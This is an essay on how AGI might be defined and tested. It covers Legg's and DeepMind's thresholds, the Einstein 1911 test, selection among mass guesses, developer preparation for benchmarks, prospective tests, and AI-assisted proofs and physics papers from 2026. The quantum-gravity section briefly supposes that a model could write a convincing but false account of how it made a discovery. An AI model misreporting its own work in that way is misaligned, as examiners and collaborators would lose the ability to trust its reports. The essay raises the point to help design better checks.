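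Hassabis can define the term as he likes if he is clear about it, but his reply is less convincing as history. He told Kantrowitz that there had always been a scientific definition of AGI, and that his standard was the original goal of the field. Legg, who suggested the name, remembers it as a label for a field of study. He says the label had no definition at first, and thinks it was perhaps a mistake not to supply one. He also says that Gubrud's earlier paper defined AGI by the kinds of thinking people do in industry and similar settings. That is close to what Legg means by AGI now, and a far easier standard to meet than discovering general relativity.

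### Lower thresholds

Legg avoids the objection by giving different names to different thresholds. He calls a system "minimal AGI" when it can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. His reasoning is close to the objection. A much higher threshold would exclude many people who we believe have general intelligence, while a lower one would include machines that still fail at things we expect of people. "Full AGI" covers everything human cognition has achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies, so the Einstein test belongs there. The level above that is superintelligence, which Legg has repeatedly tried to define, but every definition he has come up with has significant problems.

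Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* paper (2024), which Legg helped to write, divides the range more finely. An "emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill being tested, so an AI's English prose is compared with that of people who are fluent and literate in English.

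For theories of gravity, the comparison group would presumably be physicists. Einstein was one of more than a thousand, which puts him above the 99.9th percentile. A virtuoso AGI could therefore be better at physics than 99% of physicists and still fail the Einstein test.

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for the competent level, which they describe as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first system to reach it to be superhuman at many tasks already, because AI abilities are so uneven. Such a system would differ greatly from an average person, even though the threshold is modest.

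Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes such a system as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can also work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Including the copies in the definition is not a problem here, because Amodei is describing what the technology could do for the world and makes no claim about what intelligence is.

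Nobel-level ability is still not enough to guarantee a pass. Lorentz won the physics prize in 1902 and Planck won it for 1918. Both followed Einstein's work closely and neither found general relativity. (Einstein's own prize was for the photoelectric effect.)

| Threshold | What the machine has to match or beat | Would it have to be capable of finding general relativity? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | A typical person, at the cognitive tasks people can typically do | No |
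| Competent AGI | The median skilled adult, on most cognitive tasks | No |
| Virtuoso AGI | 99% of skilled adults, on most cognitive tasks | Not necessarily |
| Amodei's powerful AI | A Nobel Prize winner, in most relevant fields | Not necessarily |
| Legg's full AGI and Hassabis's AGI | The full range of human cognition | Yes, or something as deep |
| ASI as Genewein and colleagues use it | Large groups of experts, at virtually everything | Yes, and much more |

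### What the threshold does to a forecast

Legg says that when people give him very different dates for AGI, they often define it differently, and he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen. His forecast and Hassabis's are a good example.

On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). A month earlier, Hassabis had predicted AGI in two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029. Someone who read only the headlines would think Legg expected faster progress.

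When both forecasts refer to full AGI, the order reverses and Hassabis's date is earlier than Legg's. In December 2025 Legg expected full AGI to follow minimal AGI by three to six years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. If he gives minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, he probably thinks the chance reaches 50% sometime in 2027. Adding three to six years puts full AGI between about 2030 and 2033. Hassabis expects a system of that kind by late 2029, and his version is harder to achieve if it still includes the athletes.

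Legg may have shortened the gap since then, as many forecasters have moved their dates earlier. But his forecast for full AGI would match Hassabis's only if he cut the gap to about two years or less.

Kanchwala mentions Amodei's prediction, from January 2025, that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means by early 2028. If "almost all humans" means 99.9% of them, about eight million people could still be better than the AI at any given task. An AI could therefore fulfill Amodei's prediction and still fail the Einstein test.

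If the threshold for AGI is low enough, current systems already meet it, or nearly do. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought we were already beginning to move past human-level AGI towards superintelligence, while Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade. Altman and Hassabis disagree about how good current systems are, but much of the difference between their statements comes from what each of them counts as AGI.

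### What a machine that fails may already do

A test that wrongly fails a system does practical harm when people take "not AGI" to mean "not yet important". Hassabis estimates that no existing system meets his standard, but some can do things that would have seemed ample proof of intelligence a few years ago.

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce several major results in mathematics and theoretical computer science over ten days in November 2026. One was a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

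Even this would not satisfy Hassabis, who told Kantrowitz that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one. Bernhard Riemann proposed this one in 1859, so on that view the machine's part was the lesser achievement. The distinction is reasonable, and Wolf draws the same one between asking the right questions and answering known ones. But a machine that can settle the most famous problem in mathematics will change mathematicians' work even if it could not have thought of the problem.

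Other examples from 2026 have more immediate uses. Genewein and colleagues list an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and drafted the repairs. Flaws of this kind let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control of it. In another case, AI translated a program of 500,000 lines into a different programming language in under two weeks.

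Genewein and colleagues also argue that such abilities will spread even if the best models stop improving. They estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by a factor of four each year. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They warn that the trend may not last, but work that only a few companies can now afford would become widely available long before its cost fell to $1,000.

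Some workers would feel the effects of AI long before any machine matched Einstein. Legg expects that within a few years, before full AGI, a software team that once needed 100 engineers might need 20 with advanced AI tools. Like software engineering, plenty of well-paid work in law and finance is purely cognitive.

A law that required precautions only for systems that met Hassabis's standard would not have applied to the system that found the Linux flaws, although an attacker could use the same ability to break into computers. Google DeepMind does not wait for a model to meet that standard before taking precautions. Legg says the company tests its models for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping with hacking or developing biological weapons, and chooses precautions to suit the level of ability it finds. In some cases that could mean not releasing the model.

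## Can a machine pass the Einstein test without general intelligence?

A system could also pass the Einstein test without being generally intelligent. In February 2026, Asia Business Daily reported that Hassabis had said a system able to derive general relativity from 1911 knowledge would be AGI. Even if the examiners prevented all leakage, a system that made this discovery might be unable to do much else. Its developers could have built it only to search for physical theories, let it guess until one guess was bound to be right, or designed it with this particular discovery in mind.

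### Systems built to find laws

Narrow programs have been finding laws of physics for decades. Many of them use symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. In 2009, for example, Schmidt and Lipson used it to recover conservation laws from data on moving objects, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) went further with a system that also invents the concepts its laws need. They gave it data from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and sloping surfaces, including some in which the balls stood for planets. The data included the objects' positions over time but not their masses or energies. The system found a way to measure a ball's mass from how far a spring stretched when the ball hung from it. On average it found about 50 general laws, among them Newton's second law and the conservation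 of energy.

AI-Newton also came across the fact that led Einstein to general relativity. It first measured mass by how far a ball stretches a spring, which gives gravitational mass, and then by how quickly the ball bobs, which gives inertial mass. The two measurements always agreed. Einstein took this equality as a clue about the nature of gravity, whereas AI-Newton dropped one of the two definitions as redundant. The system works only on mechanics and cannot read text.

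No narrow program has found general relativity using only what was known in 1911, but one is not hard to imagine. Shalyt and colleagues describe software that starts from a theory that works at low energies and systematically searches for deeper theories that reduce to it. A similar program could start from special relativity and Newton's law, then try fields with one, four and ten numbers at each point. This is a known route to Einstein's equations.

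But somebody would first have to turn the physics of 1911 into a search problem. Fang and colleagues did this kind of work for AI-Newton when they chose the experiments and decided that the laws would consist of algebra and rates of change. Benrimoh and colleagues' rules would require the system to do it itself. A system that could would be much broader than AI-Newton, but it might still be unable to learn an office job or notice that a coworker was joking.

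### Fifty thousand guesses

Suppose each attempt by a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stating the right theory. The chance that 50,000 independent attempts all miss is (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 0.7%, so at least one would almost certainly state the right theory. On average, the right theory would appear five times among 49,995 wrong ones, and the hard part would be picking it out.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured the difference between producing a right answer and picking it out, though on much easier problems. A small language model attempted mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. It found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of the problems after 100 attempts, and for 98.44% after 10,000. But without an automatic checker, the usual methods of picking the right answer stopped improving after about 100 attempts.

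One of those methods is a vote, which returns the most common answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that a vote fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, however many attempts the model makes. If five of 50,000 attempts produced general relativity, the vote would return something more conventional, perhaps Newton's law of gravity with a delay added.

More sophisticated methods for selecting answers have helped only somewhat. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that, of 186 geometry problems a model first got wrong, 79% had a right answer somewhere in a larger pool of attempts. A method using a trained checker closed 29% of the gap between voting and perfect selection on one set of problems but only 13% on another.

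In mathematics, a computer can often check a proof automatically, so mass guessing can work well. In 1911, the best available check on a theory of gravity was Mercury's orbit. If only 1% of the wrong theories happened to give the right 43 arcseconds, about 500 of them would pass along with the five correct ones, and someone would still have to choose among them.

If the examiners search the system's output for the textbook equations, they are using knowledge that nobody had in 1911. A system that picks out the right theory itself and can justify the choice has done much of what a good physicist does, since physicists also discard most of their ideas. Shalyt and colleagues write that "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space" and think it is harder to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

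A 1 in 10,000 chance is also far better than random guessing would give. As *AI Feynman* (2019) explains, the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. With 20 symbols to choose from, there are about 2 × 10^27 strings of 21 symbols. A computer that tested a billion of them a second would need 66 billion years to test them all, nearly five times the age of the universe.

### Preparing for a famous target

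In his letter *how to test for artificial general intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng complains that AI teams end up tuning their models to published tests, at least indirectly. Developers who guess the target is relativity know the answer involves curved spacetime, and they could use that knowledge without adding any later documents to the training data. For instance, they might give extra weight to papers by Riemann and Ricci, or reward the model for preferring geometric explanations.

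The choice of vocabulary alone can make the search much shorter. If a program treats each quantity in Einstein's equations as a single symbol, the equations are eight symbols long: R_ik, −, ½, g_ik, R, =, k and T_ik, where k stands for the constant. With 20 symbols to choose from, there are about 26 billion strings of that length, and the same computer would get through them in 26 seconds. It would still have to recognise the right one, but the developers would have done much of Einstein's work when they chose the symbols.

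Developers know the answer, so they can also test many designs in private and submit only one that works. If each narrow design has a 3% chance of success, a company that tries 40 of them has a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, and the examiners would not see the failures.

Researchers can prepare a system for the test without being dishonest, because it is hard to design a system for a known problem without thinking about the solution. Peter Chang said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that once AI researchers have a metric, "people are really, really good at optimizing that metric."

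### Right predictions from the wrong law

Chang was talking about *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a study by Vafa, Chang, Mullainathan and colleagues at Harvard and MIT that has become a standard example of a model that gives right answers for the wrong reasons. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. The model read the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones.

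The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly in solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions match the true positions exactly. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes each planet stays where it is.

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits without knowing the law of gravity, so the researchers tested whether the model could apply what it had learned to a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. They gave it the forces at 1% of the positions in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find the formula that best described its predictions.

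Newton's law makes the gravitational force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers instead got five different wrong laws, one for each sample of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. The task was feasible, because a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

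The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* estimates that the model was about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models, and notes that a much larger one might succeed where it failed. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the models' predictions were poor too. But the trial was small, with ten known forces for each of five solar systems, and the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces.

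Companies have released far stronger models since. Vafa told MIT that the team was asking whether AI had yet made the leap from prediction to understanding, not whether it could. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős. According to 张, Mullainathan, the orbit study's senior author, called that a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

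In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame part of the failure on how the original model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Their model then predicted orbits well, but it did so by fitting ellipses, as Kepler had.

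The model learned something like Newton's law only when it was given just the two most recent positions. The force could then be read from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 when the model was given 100 positions.

This is good evidence that the failure is not built into this type of model. It is also a clear case of preparation, because Liu and colleagues chose two positions knowing that Newton's law needs exactly two. The restriction made the model's predictions worse, so a developer who wanted only accurate orbits would not have chosen it. The network also did not write down a law, and finding the force inside it is easier than what Vafa and colleagues asked for, which was to use the force on a new task.

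A pass on the Einstein test would be better evidence of understanding than accurate predictions of orbits, because the system has to state a theory. But the theory could still be a formula that happens to fit, like Gerber's 1898 formula for Mercury's orbit. Examiners could ask the system to apply its theory to something new, such as how much faster a clock runs on a mountain than at sea level, or whether two stars lose energy as they orbit each other. Good answers would show that the system understands gravity, but not that it understands other subjects.

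### What a pass would be worth

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of false passes, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate systems have general intelligence, and that 60% of those 20 pass the Einstein test, as do 10% of the other 80. Now suppose that preparing for a known target raises the pass rate among those 80 to 40%.

| | General systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Chance that a system that passes is general |
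|---|---|---|---|
| Little preparation | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| Heavy preparation | 12 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 12 of 44, or 27% |

A pass after little preparation triples the chance that a system is general, from 20% to 60%, but a pass after heavy preparation barely changes it. Heavy preparation might also help general systems pass, but even if 90% of them did, a pass would raise the chance to only 36%.

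Confidence after a pass also depends on how many of the 100 systems we assume are general. If only 5 are, a pass would justify 24% confidence that the system is general, even with little preparation. So two people could agree about how good the test is and still disagree about whether the system that passed it is AGI.

### Making false passes rarer

Benrimoh and colleagues would keep the target secret until they had checked the system's design, which would limit how much developers could prepare for it. If the committee picked one of 30 discoveries at random and the developers had prepared for three, they would have a 10% chance of being ready for the right one. The false-pass rate would then fall from 40% to 13%, and confidence after a pass would recover to 54%. A company could get around the secrecy by preparing for all 30, though its system might have to be fairly broad by then.

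Keeping the target discoveries secret slows the test, because the developers cannot start the final training until they receive the data. The examiners also cannot reuse a discovery once they have revealed it, and there may not be 30 suitable discoveries.

Requiring several discoveries in different sciences is the best protection against specialisation, since a program built to search for field theories would not find natural selection. In the example with little preparation, if a system had to make three discoveries and its chances of making each were independent, only 0.1% of systems without general intelligence would pass, and confidence that a passing system has general intelligence would rise to 98%. The real gain would be smaller, because a method that works for one discovery is more likely to work for the next.

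But only about 22% of the general systems would pass all three. Einstein himself made no great discovery in biology. Theories in biology are also harder to grade. A test on natural selection would need a cutoff before 1858, which would leave even less text for training than a cutoff of 1911.

If each system could submit only one answer, examiners couldn't pick the right theory out of many. The system with 50,000 guesses would again have a 1 in 10,000 chance, unless it could choose well among its guesses. A system should still be free to correct its own mistakes before it submits its answer, as Einstein did.

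The rule would not cover designs that a company had tried and discarded in private. To cover those, developers would have to register every attempt in advance, and the examiners would need to trust the developers or inspect records that companies usually keep secret.

The most direct remedy is a separate test of whether the system can do other things. But a system trained only on texts from before 1912 could not write software or summarise a modern contract, however intelligent it was. Examiners could give it work from that period, such as bookkeeping or drawing up a railway timetable, but they would have to devise a new set of tasks. They could instead test a similar system trained on modern texts, but that would be a different system from the one that found general relativity.

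## Tests that ask for a discovery nobody has made

A prospective test asks for a discovery that no one has made yet. Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have each suggested at least one. Relativity is already known, so examiners who run the Einstein test have to keep it away from the system and stop the system's developers from preparing for the test. A prospective test avoids both problems because nobody has the answer.

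### A game as good as Go

Hassabis wants to know whether an AI system could have invented Go, not just found a new move in it as AlphaGo did with move 37. In interviews he has said he would ask for a beautiful game that can be learned in minutes and played in an afternoon but takes lifetimes to master.

Examiners could measure most of this. They could estimate a game's depth by training a game-playing program on it from scratch and seeing how long the program keeps improving. A program would stop improving at noughts and crosses almost at once, whereas Go leaves so much room for improvement that its amateur ranks alone have more than thirty steps. Beauty is harder to measure because only players can judge it, and they have had thousands of years to come to appreciate Go.

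A narrow program has already passed a weaker version of this test. In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi combined the rules of existing board games, tested the new games by playing against itself, and came up with Yavalath. A player wins Yavalath by getting four pieces in a row, but loses by getting three in a row first. People bought and enjoyed it, though nobody ranks it with Go. Whether a program passes the full test therefore depends almost entirely on what "as good as Go" means.

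Hassabis also asks for a new conjecture that mathematicians find deeply meaningful. Computers have been producing conjectures for decades. Shalyt and colleagues mention Graffiti, which produced conjectures about networks of points and lines, and the Ramanujan Machine, which produces conjectures about numbers such as π. Important conjectures are much rarer. The Riemann hypothesis became famous largely because so many other results depend on it, and mathematicians could not have known how many would when Riemann proposed it in 1859.

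Examiners who can't wait that long could mix a system's conjectures with unpublished ones from good mathematicians, and ask specialists to rank them without knowing which came from the system. The examiners would learn whether the system's conjectures look as promising as the mathematicians', but probably not whether any of them is as deep as Riemann's.

### Quantum gravity, and the story of how

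General relativity and quantum theory both work very well, but physicists don't know how to combine them. If they treat gravity like the other forces, they get infinite answers that the usual methods can't remove. A theory of quantum gravity would solve this problem. Hassabis also considers it a high priority. In the conversation with Manyika that the American Academy of Arts & Sciences published, he asked what time and gravity are and how they fit with the quantum world.

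On 24 September 2025, Altman proposed a test for AGI to the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing who wrote Altman's favourite book. Altman was at the publisher Axel Springer's headquarters in Berlin, where his host, Mathias Döpfner, surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford, according to Telecomlive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*. Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could "tell you its story of how it did it", including why it had decided to work on that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be a real test of AGI, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if…*.

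Deutsch gives more weight to the story behind a theory than to the theory itself. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". He doesn't believe anyone can test for AGI the way they test software. He thinks we know that people are general intelligences because we can say how they came to care about a problem, guessed at explanations and criticised their guesses.

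However, a language model trained on many scientists' memoirs could easily write a convincing but false account of a discovery. Examiners would have to compare the account with a stored record of the system's work. They would also have to check its instructions, since a system told to "solve quantum gravity" would not have chosen the problem itself.

Windows Central objects that a system could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. Such a narrow system could also pass the Einstein test. Asking the system to tell the story of how it found the theory reduces this risk only a little, because the story wouldn't show whether the system could do unrelated work, such as running a shop.

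### Musk's new physics

Musk's criterion is the loosest. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in November 2023, he said he thought that in less than three years an AI would be able to write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said Grok might discover new physics in 2026 and almost certainly would within two years. He didn't say how new the physics had to be or who would decide.

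AI has already passed Musk's test if the test is read leniently. Shalyt and colleagues credit language models with formulas for scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the chances of different outcomes when particles collide. A strict reading would require a discovery like relativity.

| Proposer | What the machine has to do | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Invent a game as good as Go | Players, probably over many years |
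| Hassabis | Pose a conjecture that mathematicians find deeply meaningful | Mathematicians |
| Altman, with Deutsch | Solve quantum gravity, and explain how and why | Physicists for the theory, and someone like Deutsch for the explanation |
| Musk | Discover new physics | Not specified |

### No answer to leak, and none to check against

Examiners can give a prospective test, which asks for a discovery nobody has made, to the strongest model available without restricting its training data or internet access. They don't need to collect old books or train a new model, and developers can't build in the answer because nobody knows it yet.

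Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, devised a test with most of these advantages and an answer key. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Raju and colleagues asked other physicists for real results they had never published. Each resulting problem would take a leading expert about a day. In September 2026 the best models were solving about 60% of them, and by the time the set of 50 was complete, GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly 90%. The researchers then showed Astra the official answers to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the official answers, and it was right about all but one. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer.

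Raju doesn't plan a second version, because the contributors already gave him the hardest problems they could. He told Kagan-Kans that people could keep asking AI about open research, "but that's not an evaluation." When nobody knows the answer to a question, nobody can mark a response wrong, so asking it is only a research project.

Testing a prediction in physics can take decades. Astronomers checked Einstein's prediction about starlight within four years, but physicists needed 48 years to find the Higgs boson and almost a century to detect gravitational waves. Testing a theory of quantum gravity may take even longer, because the effects should become strong only at energies about a million billion times higher than the largest particle collider reaches. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, points out that people already have sophisticated candidates,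 such as string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lack the experiments to choose between them. An AI could propose another candidate without helping physicists make that choice.

Prospective tests are also prone to false fails. Physicists have worked on quantum gravity since the 1930s without an accepted solution, so they would all have failed Altman's test. A machine might fail because it isn't clever enough, or because nobody could find the theory from the evidence we have. Shalyt and colleagues suggest distinguishing these causes by also testing AI systems on invented worlds and historical discoveries, such as Hassabis's 1911 problem. If a system can find the hidden theories in those tests but no comparable new theory of the real world, the evidence we have may be insufficient.

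### What AI proved in 2026

A computer can check a mathematical proof, so mathematicians don't have to wait for an experiment. Lean, the programming language most of them use for this, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. According to VentureBeat, the proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the statement and the proof were correct. Others have since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines.

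Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The theorem concerns two quantities with almost the same formula. For a square of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of products in both formulas grows very rapidly with the size of the square, but the determinant has a shortcut that takes about n³ steps for n rows. The theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent, even one that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps.

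Both results are now proved. But people had posed both problems, and had guessed both answers correctly, long before any machine worked on them.

Both proofs are extraordinary problem-solving, since mathematicians had failed for decades to prove either conjecture and the machines had no existing proof to memorise. But neither meets the criteria that Hassabis, Altman and Musk set, because neither is a new conjecture or a result in physics. Hassabis ranks posing a great conjecture above proving one, so he can accept both proofs without changing his mind.

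A long proof may still contain new ideas that its first readers miss. Shalyt and colleagues mention an earlier case from 2026, in which Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials. The construction was opaque at first, but people later interpreted it geometrically and generalised it. Mathematicians have only begun to write readable accounts of the Riemann proof, so it is too early to say that it contains no new framework. If they find one, they will have to decide how to divide the credit between the machine that used it and the people who recognised its usefulness.

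### Solutions, laws and frameworks

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries into three rough categories. Category A covers new solutions and capabilities, such as the transistor and AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes. Category B covers new equations and laws, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Category C covers new mathematical frameworks and principles, such as calculus. General relativity belongs in C, while Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 solution of its equations, which describes the space around a star or a black hole, is closer to A.

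They found many AI discoveries in category A and some in category B, including a formula for how concentrated dark matter is. In July 2026, they could put only a question mark in category C.

Both November proofs belong in A, since each solves an existing problem. A collaboration in physics is a similar case. The physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for defining the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, on a grid of separate points, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof. VentureBeat quotes Craig as calling it "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice." The Chinese site Huxiu reported on 30 November that AI had still made no generally recognised major discovery in physics.

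Shalyt and colleagues blame this partly on training. Good physicists have a feeling for which questions are worth the effort, but they rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from. Developers also train models to give answers that most people find sensible, whereas a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most people at first, and Einstein held on to his for years. This explanation seems plausible, though nobody has tested it directly. There may also be a simpler reason. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof, but no program can yet distinguish good questions from dull ones.

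### A theory of gravity written with GPT-6 Astra

On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published what looked like an attempt at category C, on the problem that Altman had put to Deutsch. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and on OpenAI's reasoning team, developed several of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months.

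Chandrasekaran starts with a region of spacetime called a causal diamond, which contains everything that one event can influence and that can influence a later event. Two cones of light rays enclose it. He describes gravity by what happens on those cones, turns that description into a quantum theory, and glues neighbouring diamonds together. One of his calculations gives a finite result where the usual method of successive approximations gives an infinite one.

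He also defines a kind of clock from the distance a light ray travels to reach the corner where the cones meet. Gravitational waves lengthen that distance. He argues that if the clock's reading has an upper limit, the diamond can be in only finitely many independent quantum states. From this he derives the accepted formula for a black hole's entropy, a measure of how many hidden arrangements the black hole could have. He also recovers Einstein's equations at low energies.

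Chandrasekaran lists much that is still missing from the theory. He hasn't shown that his choices are the only possible ones, so another version of the theory might predict different probabilities for the same measurement. He also hasn't calculated how two gravitons, the particles of gravity, would scatter off each other, which he considers an important test.

*Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (Mogni, 2026) appeared four days later and argues that two steps towards the finite number of states don't hold up as they stand. The first problem is that quantum theory makes the gravitational field jitter even in empty space, which lengthens the light ray's journey. In a simplified version of the theory, Mogni included jitter on shorter and shorter scales and found that the smallest possible clock reading grew without limit. A diamond with a limited reading would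 then have no states at all. Mogni leaves open whether the same happens in the full theory. The second problem is closer to circular reasoning, because a sum in the argument is finite only if the number of states is already finite.

Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London reached a similar verdict on that step. In Oppenheim (2026), *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, he calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but says the work "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". He had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against them. The agents listed 21 obstacles and judged that the paper solved one minor one, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and didn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim is working on a rival theory and didn't check every detail of the agents' work, so those counts deserve less weight than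 Mogni's calculation, which other physicists can check line by line.

张 reports that the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit saw no real progress in the paper, while Farmer noted that parts of it overlap with earlier research and that it makes no new testable predictions. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought the paper made some progress, but doubted that a similar one would have attracted so much attention before AI.

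GPT-6 Astra therefore hasn't passed Altman's test. Physicists have not accepted the theory, and the account of how it was developed comes largely from Chandrasekaran. According to a Brazilian press report mentioned in atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), he described his part as choosing the question, setting the physical assumptions and judging the answers. Deutsch would say that the thinking happens in those tasks.

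Even if the theory were right, it would be hard to tell how much credit the model deserved. The collaboration used about 400 million tokens, as much text as some 3,000 novels, and Chandrasekaran hasn't said in detail which parts the model did. To find out, examiners could keep a record of every exchange and then give a fresh copy of the model only the original question. If it made no progress without the physicist's suggestions, those suggestions were a large part of the discovery.

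### Do the critics keep moving the bar?

After each success, somebody says that the machine still hasn't done the important part. It is fair to ask whether anything would satisfy them.

The dates show that most of the people discussed here did not invent a new requirement to avoid admitting that a machine had met the old one. Hassabis was asking for a new Go and for new hypotheses before any of the November proofs existed. In 2025, Wolf distinguished asking questions from answering them, and Shalyt and colleagues published their question mark four months before the Riemann proof.

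In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes be too bored to play. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. People then rightly stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, because a program without general intelligence had passed the test. Changing a test for that reason is learning from the result, but a critic who can't say what was wrong with the old test is making an excuse.

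Enthusiasts can also lower the standard. Oppenheim writes that Altman and Brockman both shared Chandrasekaran's paper when it came out, before anyone had had time to check it. They head the company whose model helped write the paper, so they would be poor judges of whether a machine had solved quantum gravity.

Phrases like "deeply meaningful" and "as good as Go" are vague enough that a critic can always ask for more depth and an enthusiast can always find some. Oppenheim proposes that physicists agree on checks before the next candidate theory arrives. He would ask whether the theory gets a black hole's entropy by counting its states, has the symmetry of general relativity, and turns into general relativity when quantum effects are negligible. Such checks can rule out a theory but can't show that it is true. String theorists correctly counted the states of certain black holes in 1996, but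 physicists still don't know whether string theory describes our universe.

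## Tests that ask for money or paid work

Earnings are much quicker to check than a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists may need decades to evaluate. OpenAI defines AGI by the economic value of the work a machine can do, and its contracts with Microsoft once reportedly included a profit threshold. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg and now heads Microsoft's AI division, has proposed a test that requires the machine to make money.

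### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposes giving an AI $100,000 to invest and a few months to make $1 million on a retail website. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run advertising campaigns. People could open the bank account, sign documents and approve certain steps, but the AI would do everything else.

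Suleyman offered this as a test for "artificial capable intelligence" rather than AGI, and he placed such intelligence between the AI of 2023 and AGI. He wrote that "we don't want to know whether the machine is intelligent as such", only what it can do. He thought a system that could pass might be only two years away. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he was still watching for such a system in January 2026, and that by then he had added that the AI must make the money legally.

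The original instruction doesn't specify whether the $1 million is sales or profit, which matters a great deal. Suppose an online shop spends all its money on stock each month, sells everything and earns 5% on that money after costs. If the owner starts with $100,000 and reinvests the proceeds, total sales pass $1 million in eight months, but the $100,000 takes nearly four years to grow to $1 million. Growing it tenfold in six months would require a return of 47% a month.

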